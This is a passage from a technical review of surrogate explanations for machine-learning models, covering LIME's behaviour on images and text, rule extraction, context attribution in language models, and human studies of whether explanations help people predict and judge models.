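A test from September 2026 used local surrogates and was more successful. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained networks to recognize five kinds of sound. For each target sound, they trained one network on clips that also contained a second sound, such as laughter with applause, and another on clips without it. They explained the networks' predictions in these steps:

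1. They silenced random parts of a clip, ran the altered copies through the network, and fitted a random forest that predicted the network's output from which parts were silent.
2. They kept the most important tenth of the clip and silenced the rest.
3. Six audio-language models described what remained.
4. A language model condensed each model's descriptions of 30 clips into five concepts for the class. The researchers kept a concept if at least three of the six audio-language models supported it.

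They also tested each network on clips without the second sound. Each score below is the average of the share of target clips the network recognized and the share of other clips it rejected.

| Target sound | Second sound | Score with second sound | Score without it | Related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male Speech" |
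| Liquid | Female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | none |

The score fell significantly for the first four networks, so they had learned the second sound as a shortcut. Three of these four shortcuts appeared clearly in the explanations, but there were only hints of the fourth, the wind. The clock did not appear in the explanations, and the dog network had not learned to rely on it. The explanations of the networks trained without a second sound did not include one.

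Some other concepts were misleading. For the applause network trained without laughter, the list included "Explosion" and "Beep". Bolaños and colleagues think the audio-language models mistook applause for an explosion and cut-off music for a beep. A user who didn't know about the laughter would have had to investigate all such concepts, but a short list is much easier to check than hundreds of separate explanations. The method has so far been tested on only a few cues, all with simple names. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes finding spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods.

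### Rudin's case against surrogates

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, people should use readable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones. A surrogate that matched the original model exactly would make the original unnecessary, and any other surrogate gives some wrong explanations. If the two models agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a user who can't tell which ones has no reason to trust any of them, or the original model. Someone also has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

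Rudin's example about race is harder to answer than the argument from 90% agreement. When the surrogate and the network give different outputs, a user can compare them, notice the difference and disregard the explanation. In the race example, this check fails because the outputs match even though the reason given is false.

Rudin's proposal depends on readable models that predict well enough. She calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict, particularly for tables of meaningful features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of true and false positives were similar to those of three rules produced by the rule-list program CORELS. Those rules used only age, sex and the number of past offenses. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where different algorithms performed within 1% of each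 other on a fixed data set. Reading the models' results and correcting the data brought larger gains.

Lakkaraju and colleagues give the usual reply, that complex models typically predict better than readable ones. The promoter data support this, since the networks beat C4.5's trees by 6.2 points. But C4.5 searches greedily and may have missed a better tree, and Rudin objects to judging readable models by decades-old algorithms.

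A user could replace the network with Trepan's tree. The tree would make three more errors per 100 promoter cases than the network, but its fidelity would no longer matter because it would be the model making the predictions. Using a surrogate this way isn't always a good choice. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for insurance costs predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Vidal and Ferry connect Rudin's criticism with the demand for higher fidelity. They point out that programs for finding optimal trees and rule lists could also build surrogates if given the network's outputs in place of the true labels. If even the best tree of a given size often disagreed with the network on the data used to fit it, the user would know that the size limit caused the disagreement, not a poor search.

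Another reply to Rudin is that an imperfect surrogate can still help people find faults. She accepts this in at least one case, where a network that read X-rays used the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment and not the patient. Rudin writes that even an explanation of an opaque model would have exposed this. Adebayo and colleagues' results make that less certain, because most of their participants did not reject faulty networks even after a warning.

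An explanation does not need to be as reliable for finding faults as for justifying a decision. An engineer can investigate ten suspected faults and benefit if one is real, but a defendant receives only one explanation, so it has to be right.

Rudin proposes that regulators could forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require organizations that introduce opaque models to report the accuracy of readable ones. Users of a surrogate could then compare it with those readable models. Neither rule would help an auditor examining a network that is already in use.

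### What to do about a disagreement

The simplest response is to withhold the explanation when the surrogate's output differs from the network's. This avoids giving reasons for an answer the network did not give. But on the promoter data, it would leave users without an explanation in the cases where the network was most often wrong. It would be better to tell the user about the disagreement and send the case to a person for review. Withholding also doesn't help when the surrogate matches the network's output for the wrong reason.

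Someone can also *refit the surrogate near the case*. "Output whatever a is" fails for the two-of-three network at (0, 1, 1). The rule "output 1 if b and c both hold" matches the network there and on the three inputs that differ from it in one condition. It is wrong on (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), which are further away, so its user needs to know where it applies. Refitting also lets someone try one setting after another until the outputs match. The final surrogate should therefore be tested on new inputs near the case, and its user should know how many versions were tried before it.

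A third option is to *report the error with each case*, as Burger recommends for local surrogates and REASONX does for the leaves of a tree. However, a leaf may contain few test cases. If the tree and the network agree on all 20 test cases at a leaf, the true rate of disagreement there could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 cases with no disagreement. These error rates compare only outputs, so they can't show whether the stated reason is correct.

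The most direct check is to test the stated reason on the network itself. Suppose a surrogate attributes the output for (0, 1, 1) to b and c both being 1. If this is right, changing a should leave the output at 1, and switching off b or c should change it to 0. All three predictions hold for the network. If another surrogate attributes the output for (1, 1, 1) to a alone, keeping a on and switching off b and c changes the output to 0, so a was not enough. The spurious score and the test of audio networks on clips without the second sound both apply this idea to many inputs at once.

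These tests also have weaknesses, since an edited input may be unrealistic and the network may react to the editing itself. A feature may seem irrelevant because the network can use another in its place, as when temperature is recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, so it helps to change related features together as well as separately. People can also build models whose surrogate explanations are misleading, which is a reason to test the network independently when its owner would benefit from a favorable explanation.

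## Do surrogates work for image and language models?

A condition such as "age > 40" means the same thing for every patient, but a condition on a single pixel can mean different things in different images. If a handwritten digit moves a few pixels to the right, a pixel that was part of a stroke may become background. Tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, have a similar problem because the effect of one token depends on the tokens around it. Surrogates for images and text therefore need larger units, such as image patches, words or sentences, and the choice of units limits what they can explain.

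Surrogates for image and language models also take more computation. A small network can classify thousands of made-up loan applicants in a moment, but each altered image or text needs a full run of a large model. LIME's default settings require 1,000 such runs for an image and 5,000 for a text.

### What LIME measures in an image

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) extends the analysis of tabular LIME to images. By default, the software hides each patch with a probability of one half by filling it with its average color. With many altered images and a wide kernel, a patch's weight is again the network's average output when the patch is visible minus its average output when the patch is hidden. If the conditions of the two-of-three network were patches, each would therefore still have a weight of 0.5.

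By this account, LIME's default kernel is fairly wide. It uses cosine distance and gives an image with half its patches hidden a weight of about 0.5. The vanishing weights that Tan and colleagues described come from a different distance measure, which grows much faster as LIME hides more patches.

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the weights for a simple shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the image contains the shape within a single patch, that patch has a weight of 1 and the others have 0. If the shape extends over p patches and LIME paints hidden patches black, each of those p patches has a weight of about 1/2^(p−1), even if it contains only a corner of the shape. LIME finds the right patches, but the weights shrink quickly as p grows. For a shape that covers eight patches, each weight is about 0.008, and only about four of the 1,000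 altered images would show the whole shape, so sampling noise could easily hide the weights.

For a linear network, the weight doesn't depend on the kernel width:

weight of a patch = sum over its pixels u of λᵤ(xᵤ − rᵤ)

Here λᵤ is the network's slope for pixel u, xᵤ is the pixel's value and rᵤ is the value that replaces it. Replacing a patch of uniform color with its average changes nothing, so under the default settings LIME gives the patch zero weight, however much the network depends on it. A network that recognized airplanes by a clear blue sky could rely on patches that LIME never highlights.

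The linear formula also connects LIME with *integrated gradients*, a method that scores each pixel by

(xᵤ − rᵤ) × (average slope for pixel u along the straight line from r to x)

If the network is smooth, adding up these scores within each patch should give roughly LIME's weights. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this on 1,000 images per network. They used the Jaccard index to compare the five patches with the largest weights under each method.

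| Network | Layers | Type of image | Overlap of top five patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 1 | small (CIFAR-10) | 0.99 |
| VGG-like | 4 | small (CIFAR-10) | 0.81 |
| VGG-like | 8 | small (CIFAR-10) | 0.75 |
| VGG-like | 12 | small (CIFAR-10) | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | 88 | photographs | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | 121 | photographs | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | 159 | photographs | 0.35 |

Random choice would give about 0.05, and 0.35 corresponds to two or three shared patches out of five. The link is therefore stronger than chance but weak for the networks people use, and the weights often differ even where the lists agree. It disappears for models that aren't smooth. A random forest's output changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and so are its integrated gradients. Where the link holds, integrated gradients take much less computation, about 20 gradient calculations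 instead of 1,000 queries, but they require access to the network's internals.

The proof that LIME's weights converge offers little practical assurance because the number of altered images it requires grows with exp(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, this factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. In repeated runs on simple models, however, 1,000 images were enough to match the predicted weights closely.

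### What LIME measures in a text

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) studies classifiers that use TF-IDF, which scores a word by how often it occurs in a document and how rare it is in others. The paper assumes that LIME draws many altered documents and keeps every word in its formula.

One of their examples is a small tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review and a wide kernel, their formulas give "food" a weight of 0.7, the other two words 0.2 each, and all remaining words almost nothing. So LIME picks out the right words, but a reader can't tell from the two weights of 0.2 that "about" and "everything" count only together.

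If the conditions of the two-of-three network were words in a long text, LIME would give each a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, even though the function is the same. The weights differ because the text version of LIME first picks how many words to delete, with every number equally likely, so its samples are nearly complete or nearly empty more often than those of the image version.

For a linear classifier, the weight LIME gives a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's coefficient and its TF-IDF score. The factor is above 1 because the software rescales each document's scores, so deleting some words raises the scores of the rest. This result also assumes a wide kernel and a document with many words, none of which dominates.

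The kernel width can also reverse the sign of a word's weight. In one review, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and find the default of 0.25 unsatisfactory in many respects.

### LIME and attention weights

Attention weights seem to offer an explanation of a language model that takes less computation than a surrogate. The weights in each head determine how much information the head takes from each token, and anyone with access to the model can read them after a single run.

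Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared them with LIME by deriving LIME's weights for a small attention-based classifier. With one head, a word's LIME weight is approximately proportional to

W(αv − α₀v₀)

where α is the attention to the word, v is the vector of information that the head takes from it, and W is the final layer, which turns that information into a score. The terms α₀ and v₀ are the same quantities for the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. With several heads, the formula averages over them.

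The attention weight α is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against a class. It also leaves out the later computation, so a word can receive a lot of attention and still have no effect on the output if Wv is zero. In one film review that Lopardo and colleagues explained, both ways of combining the heads' attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, while none of the other methods did. LIME can also miss a word's contribution, because it gives the word a weight near zero when the placeholder that replaces it contributes as much.

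The derivation assumes a single attention layer with no further non-linear steps, a long document in which no word repeats, and a wide kernel. In experiments the formula also worked for documents with some repeated words. Modern language models have many layers, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could build up from one layer to the next.

### Rules for image networks

LIME explains one image at a time. In 2025, researchers used an algorithm called FidexGlo to extract global rule sets from convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition. FidexGlo builds a rule for each training image by repeatedly adding the condition that most improves agreement with the network. It then ranks the rules by how many images they cover and, starting from the top, keeps rules until every training image is covered by at least one.

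The first version used single pixels as conditions. *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, by Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, added conditions on patches. They trained one network to guess the class from a single patch of 7 × 7 or 8 × 8 pixels and its position. They then trained a second network on the image and these guesses, and extracted rules from it. A condition might be that the patch at a certain position has at least a 68% probability of being part of a zero.

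The table compares the two versions on handwritten digits (MNIST), happy and other faces (FER2013), photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and cracks in buildings.

| Data set | Conditions | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pixels | 6,064 | 5.6 | 96.4% |
| MNIST | patches and pixels | 1,825 | 3.2 | 99.1% |
| FER2013 | pixels | 6,765 | 4.4 | 93.1% |
| FER2013 | patches and pixels | 7,277 | 3.8 | 91.5% |
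| CIFAR-10 | patches and pixels | 22,233 | 4.0 | 76.6% |
| Cracks | pixels | 1,104 | 14.2 | 99.3% |

Patches reduced the number of rules by 70% on the digits but not on the faces. The pixel results are averages over ten networks, while each patch result comes from one run.

None of these rule sets is short enough to read as a whole. The one for CIFAR-10 has nearly one rule for every two training images, and its average rule covers only six images. Boutay and colleagues explain that a cat can appear anywhere in a photograph, at any size and angle, whereas digits and faces are usually centered. They also required every rule to agree perfectly with the network on the training images, which excludes broad rules with a few exceptions.

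The fidelity figures are inflated because an image that no rule covers counts as agreement. On CIFAR-10, 24.4% of the test images had no rule, and fidelity on the rest works out at only 69%. Excluding uncovered images in the same way gives 99.0% for the digits and 89.9% for the faces. On the faces, always answering "not happy" would be right about three quarters of the time.

Individual rules can still be informative. One rule for the digit 9 requires three patches near the loop to look like parts of a 9. An 8 could pass all three tests, so the rule also requires a patch lower down not to look like part of an 8. But another opaque network classifies the patches, and it was right for only 51% of them on MNIST and 33% on CIFAR-10. One rule for trucks relies partly on a patch that this network classifies as a frog, probably because of the patch's colors.

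The method also can't explain an existing network, because the network must take the patch guesses as inputs. Someone choosing a new network would lose little accuracy by using the method, since Boutay and colleagues' networks came within half a point of an ordinary network on all three data sets.

### Which parts of the context support an answer?

A language model often answers from a context that the user supplies, such as a news article. *ContextCite* (2024) fits a linear surrogate to find out which parts of the context led to a given sentence of the answer. It works much like LIME, but removes parts of the context, such as sentences. After each random removal, the model runs once on what is left to compute the probability p of the original sentence, without writing a new answer. ContextCite converts p into log(p / (1 − p)), which suits a linear formula better because it has no upper or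 lower limit. It then fits the formula by Lasso and uses the weight of each part as its score.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that this can take fewer runs than there are parts, because a model often relies on only a few of them. The ContextCite researchers tested the idea by having Llama-3-8B summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 1,000 questions. They counted a part as relevant if removing it alone changed the sentence's probability by at least a factor of two. Few parts were relevant, and a surrogate needed only a small number of runs to predict the effects of removals well.

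Random removal can delete several parts at once, so it can detect a fact that the context states twice. But it also leaves texts full of gaps, and a surrogate that fits those texts may not describe the effect of realistic edits. The scores also apply to only one exact wording. If removing a part makes the model state the same fact in different words, the probability of the original sentence falls even though the answer's content would not change.

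Querying a smaller model instead saves money, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that the resulting scores were less faithful to the original model. The paper develops faster ways to measure the effect of removing each part of the input.

### Surrogates with interactions

Suppose that a context has three relevant sentences and the model gives a certain answer when at least two of them are present. This is the two-of-three network again, and a linear surrogate with equal weights has an R² of 0.75. To get the rest, write 1 for a sentence that is present and −1 for one that is missing. The network's output is then exactly

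f = 1/2 + (a + b + c)/4 − abc/4

This is the function's Fourier expansion, a sum in which each term is a product of some of the inputs. Over all eight combinations, each of the four terms after the constant accounts for a quarter of the variation. The linear formula includes three of them and leaves out the interaction abc.

With 100 parts, there are about 10³⁰ possible terms. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that nearly all of them are negligible and uses a sparse Fourier transform to look for the few large ones without calculating the rest. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), SPEX was the first robust method of finding interactions to handle about 1,000 features, while an earlier framework could handle only about 20. *SPEX* supports the method with experiments but leaves the theoretical analysis to future work.

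ProxySPEX adds an intermediate surrogate. It fits gradient-boosted trees to the language model's outputs on randomly masked inputs. These are a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the Fourier terms from the trees, and about 200 terms are enough to represent the trees well. That is still far more than a person would read, so a user would see only the largest terms.

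The experiments used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n queries for n features. Explaining a single output therefore takes roughly 1,300 to 5,300 runs of the language model for 100 features, and 20,000 to 80,000 for 1,000 features. The trees may also miss interactions such as XOR, because their tests are chosen greedily, as in Trepan.

### Compact rules for text classifiers

The methods above explain one output at a time. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, looked for one short rule that covers all of a classifier's decisions. They studied language models fine-tuned (trained further) for tasks such as detecting spam. J-Miner is decompositional, but instead of extracting rules layer by layer as DeepRED does, it translates the hidden layers into words:

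1. It runs a text through the classifier and records the hidden activations at every token, in a range of middle and later layers.
2. It converts each set of activations into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary, using an estimate of how that layer affects the last one. A word counts as active for the text if it is among the top scorers at any point.
3. It compares how often each word is active in the two classes that the classifier predicts, and keeps the words with the largest difference, for example 16 of them.
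4. It fits a rule that predicts the classifier's decision from which of these words are active. The rule is either a weighted sum or a combination of at most five conditions joined by AND and OR.

The same rule then applies to every new text. Gao and colleagues compared J-Miner with rules based on 16 words that appear in the text. The table gives fidelity in percent for classifiers built on a model with 0.8 billion parameters.

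| Task | Most common class | 16 literal words | J-Miner, five conditions | J-Miner, 16 weighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 50.0 | 92.3 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
| Formality | 51.5 | 78.7 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
| Toxicity | 57.2 | 61.0 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 52.2 | 69.8 | 83.3 | 89.5 |
| Sentiment | 56.2 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Sarcasm | 54.8 | 66.3 | 69.3 | 75.0 |
| Average | 53.7 | 71.7 | 86.0 | 88.8 |

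Even with one active word, fidelity averaged 76.7%. Gao and colleagues also tested other models, with up to about 4 billion parameters, on four of the tasks, and fidelity ranged from 77.3% to 95.3%. J-Miner did badly on HateXplain, a hate-speech task with more than two classes, where its fidelity of 66.0% was hardly better than the 65.3% for literal words.

Agreement was much lower where the classifier was wrong. The 16-word rules repeated 66.2% of 281 mistakes. When Gao and colleagues kept the same words but refitted the rules to the correct answers, the rules still repeated 63.7%. The rules therefore reproduced mistakes mostly because of the hidden activations, not because they were fitted to the classifier's decisions.

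The words in the rules are also easy to misread. In the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the word "amazing" was active at "soooo", although the message is negative and doesn't contain "amazing". On average, only 9.8% of activations came from a word that was in the text. "Amazing" is therefore a label for a pattern inside the network, and its ordinary meaning is only a clue to what the pattern responds to.

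To check whether the rules identified text that affects the classifier, the researchers deleted the words where the most influential condition was active. The classifier's score moved in the predicted direction 12.5 percentage points more often than after random deletions. In one toxic message, deleting "dark" and "shameless" reversed the decision, while deleting "won" and "best" did not. Deleting words can change several conditions at once, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

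In a final experiment, fidelity rose while faithfulness fell: the rule agreed with the classifier more often but relied on a less accurate picture of what was happening inside it. Gao and colleagues trained a small text model to predict which of the 16 words would be active, so that the rule could run without the original classifier. With this training alone, fidelity averaged 91.1%, and the small model got all 16 words right for 18.4% of texts. When they also trained it to match the classifier's decisions, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but the share of texts with all 16 words right fell to 17.1%.

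### Longer answers and agents

J-Miner's results concern classifiers that choose from a fixed list of classes. The theory of LIME for text assumes a model with a single numerical output. A chatbot doesn't choose its answer from a fixed list, and many different answers can be equally good.

ContextCite comes closest to explaining a long answer, because it treats each sentence separately. But each sentence a model writes also depends on the ones before it. If a source shaped the first sentence and the rest followed from that sentence, a surrogate that holds the earlier text fixed may give the source little weight in later sentences.

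Agents, which carry out a task over many steps by running programs or searching the web, are even harder to explain with surrogates. Suppose an agent reads an error message, opens a file and then deletes it. Someone could remove the error message from the record and measure how likely the agent is to delete the file, but this would explain only that step. To measure the message's effect on the whole task, they would have to restart the agent without it. The agent might then open a different file, and every later step would have different inputs, so there would be no fixed output for a surrogate to predict. A surrogate could instead predict a summary, such as whether the agent deleted anything, but every perturbation would then require a full run of the task. None of the experiments with ContextCite, SPEX, ProxySPEX or J-Miner described here tested surrogates in this way.

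## Do surrogates help people predict and judge a model?

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still be useless to its reader, so researchers have to test it with people. Most tests measure either how well people judge whether a model deserves trust or how well they predict its output.

### LIME's tests with people

After testing LIME on simulated users, Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments on how people judge models. Two used the newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, which contain misleading headers and author names. The researchers trained one support vector machine on the original messages and another on messages with many of these features removed. To test how well each model worked on other text, they collected 819 web pages on each topic.

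| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who relied on test accuracy would choose the worse classifier. In the first experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, saw explanations from both classifiers side by side. They knew the basics of religion but weren't experts in machine learning. Each looked at six messages, with up to six words per explanation, then said which classifier would do better in the real world. The researchers tried four versions with 100 workers each, and workers generally chose the better classifier in all four. They did best with LIME explanations of messages chosen by submodular pick. But no group chose without explanations, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the explanations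 added.

In the second experiment, workers tried to improve the worse classifier. Each saw ten messages, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier. Ten workers produced ten classifiers, five new workers then repeated the process on each, and a third round brought the total to 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers never saw those pages. The three rounds took about 11 minutes of work and removed 200 words on average when submodular pick chose the messages, compared with 157 when they were chosen at random. The workers only had to recognize that a word like "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, without understanding how the classifier combined its words. A plain list of the classifier's most influential words might have worked as well.

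The third experiment used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf was in snow and no husky was, so it learned to go by the background. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of its predictions, including two mistakes: a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. They said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered the same questions after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions.

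| Response | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group answered twice without explanations, so some students might have changed their answers just from a second look at the two mistakes. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether LIME helps people tell good models from bad ones or just makes them warier of all models. Snow was also an easy cue, since nearly half the students had already thought of it. Adebayo and colleagues found explanations much less successful for cues that people did not suspect.

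*Conversational Explanations* (2025) uses a task similar to LIME's first experiment. Participants choose the most accurate of three image classifiers that make the same decisions, so only the explanations differ. The researchers picked images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations. A good score therefore shows that people can read the explanations, but not that a sensible explanation usually indicates an accurate model. The newsgroup experiment has the same limitation, because the researchers had removed the words that would look wrong from one classifier's training data.

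### Predicting the model's output

None of these experiments asked people to predict what a model would do. A model is *simulatable* if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in two ways in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In *forward simulation*, people study examples and then predict the model's outputs for new inputs. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

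Suppose someone is shown LIME's formula, −0.25 + 0.5(a + b + c), and told that the two-of-three network outputs 1 for (1, 1, 1), then has to predict the output for (1, 1, 0). The formula gives 0.75, so a reader who does the sum will correctly predict 1. A reader who only notices that c has a weight of 0.5 may expect the output to change, even though the formula's fidelity is the same for both readers.

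In the forward test, Hase and Bansal explained different inputs from the ones participants had to predict, because a LIME explanation includes the surrogate's prediction and would give away the answer. They also balanced the model's right and wrong predictions, so that people who guessed the true label would be right only half the time. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs for new cases, then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again.

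The models were neural networks that classified film reviews or predicted income from the Adult data. Besides LIME, the experiment covered four other methods:

- *Anchors* gives a rule under which the model's output will very probably stay the same.
- *Decision boundary* shows a series of edits that change the model's output.
- *Prototype* shows a similar example that the model uses for comparison.
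- *Composite* combines all four.

Before seeing explanations, the students predicted 70.7% of outputs correctly for the income data and 62.7% for the reviews. The table shows the change afterwards in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Income data (table) | Film reviews (text) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
| Anchors | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 |
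| Prototype | +1.7 ± 10.1 | +3.7 ± 9.7 |
| Composite | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +3.8 ± 11.1 |

Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons in all, including those grouped by type of test, and only two were statistically significant at the 5% level. One was LIME's gain on the income data (p = 0.014), where the true gain could be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. The other was the prototype method's gain of 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. About one in 20 comparisons would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if no explanation helped. Practice could have helped in the second round, but it probably doesn't fully explain LIME's gain, because the composite method gained almost nothing on the same data.

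One film review shows how LIME can fail on text. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME explained the rating with a formula that had a constant of 0.91 and five words, each weighted below 0.04. Replacing three of those words changed the model's output to negative, although nothing in the formula suggested that it would.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For the reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

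*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a much larger trial, in which 1,150 participants predicted the outputs of image classifiers, including one trained on a biased set of huskies and wolves. Unlike LIME's experiment, it included a group that saw no explanations and a group that saw maps highlighting striking parts of each image, regardless of what the classifier used. The group that saw these maps made worse predictions than the group that saw no explanations.

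Because such trials are slow and expensive, some researchers replace the people with software. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a program to take Hase and Bansal's forward test on tabular data. With 16 training examples, it scored 94.2% with LIME, 89.2% with Anchors and 82.3% with no explanation. People scored 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7%. The program's scores gave the same ranking but overestimated how well people would do. Some researchers now also use language models in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations, so a high score may show only that the language model is good at the task.

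### How faithful does an explanation have to be?

Comparisons of real methods can't easily test whether more faithful explanations help people more, because the explanations also differ in length and appearance. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore made their own explanations for *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They generated jagged curves, each containing a peak or a valley that determined its class, and told 200 participants that an AI had classified the curves. A colored band marked the part of the curve that supposedly drove the decision. The band covered exactly the right part for some participants, but the researchers shifted it to one side for others. After 20 practice curves with feedback, the participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more and described the pattern it used.

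| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The drop in accuracy from 100% to 85% overlap could be due to chance, but people did clearly worse at 70% overlap, and at 55% their accuracy had little room to fall further. With perfect explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, but many others were close to guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the right pattern, so a person may predict a model well without being able to state its rule.

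The participants were poor judges of their own understanding. When the explanations were perfect, 59% said that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap. Overlap in this experiment isn't the same as a fidelity score, so the results don't imply that a tree with 85% fidelity is good enough.

### More confidence without better decisions

Professionals can overrate their understanding too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model of the Adult income data and one of two tools, either SHAP or a generalized additive model, which people can read directly. On average, each person found 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared. Most noticed that data from 1994 might be out of date, but the participants spotted the four faults planted in the data itself only 11 times out of a possible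 44. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

One of these faults was that a tenth of the high earners had their age entered as 38, which produced a spike in the chart. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Age plausibly influences income, so the spike was easier to explain away than the word "Posting" in a classifier of religious messages.

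Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but few in either group voiced suspicion, and the two groups rated the model about equally ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated it favorably. Those who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP and found the task less demanding, which gives some support to Rudin's preference for readable models.

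Experience seems to help, as the more experienced participants in the survey were less inclined to approve a model with nonsensical explanations. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists. They found that novices used such tools out of curiosity, while experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions as well as opinions. In 3,735 reviews, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, judged whether cases were risky. They always saw a model's score, either alone or with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation. No kind reliably improved their accuracy, but several made them more confident. With the kind that raised confidence most, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 58% higher than without an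 explanation, while the odds of a correct decision were practically unchanged. The accuracy estimates were too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Explanations that scored better on standard tests of faithfulness were not clearer to the analysts.

### Tables, trees and rules

Researchers who extract trees and rules usually count nodes or terms instead of testing how well people can use them. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) had people solve problems using decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules or oblique rules. Conditions in oblique rules can combine several features, as in "income + savings > 9.5". People were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, and voted them the easiest to use.

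A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the class for each, like the eight-row table that introduced the two-of-three network. That table has 24 entries for its conditions, while the tree has five tests and the shortest set of plain rules has six terms. Although the table is the largest of the three, a reader can find the right row without following branches or checking one rule after another, and each feature always appears in the same column. Counting nodes or terms therefore can't establish which of two formats is more readable. Tables are likely to lose their advantage as models grow, since a full table for ten yes/no conditions has 1,024 rows.

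Size is a better guide within one format. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found models with few features easier to simulate. But shorter explanations don't always seem better to readers. In the fraud study, explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence. None of these experiments gave people trees from Trepan or rules from RxREN or DeepRED, and Huysmans and colleagues did not include m-of-n tests among their formats. The evidence that those surrogates are readable therefore consists largely of counts of their size.

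### When explanations helped

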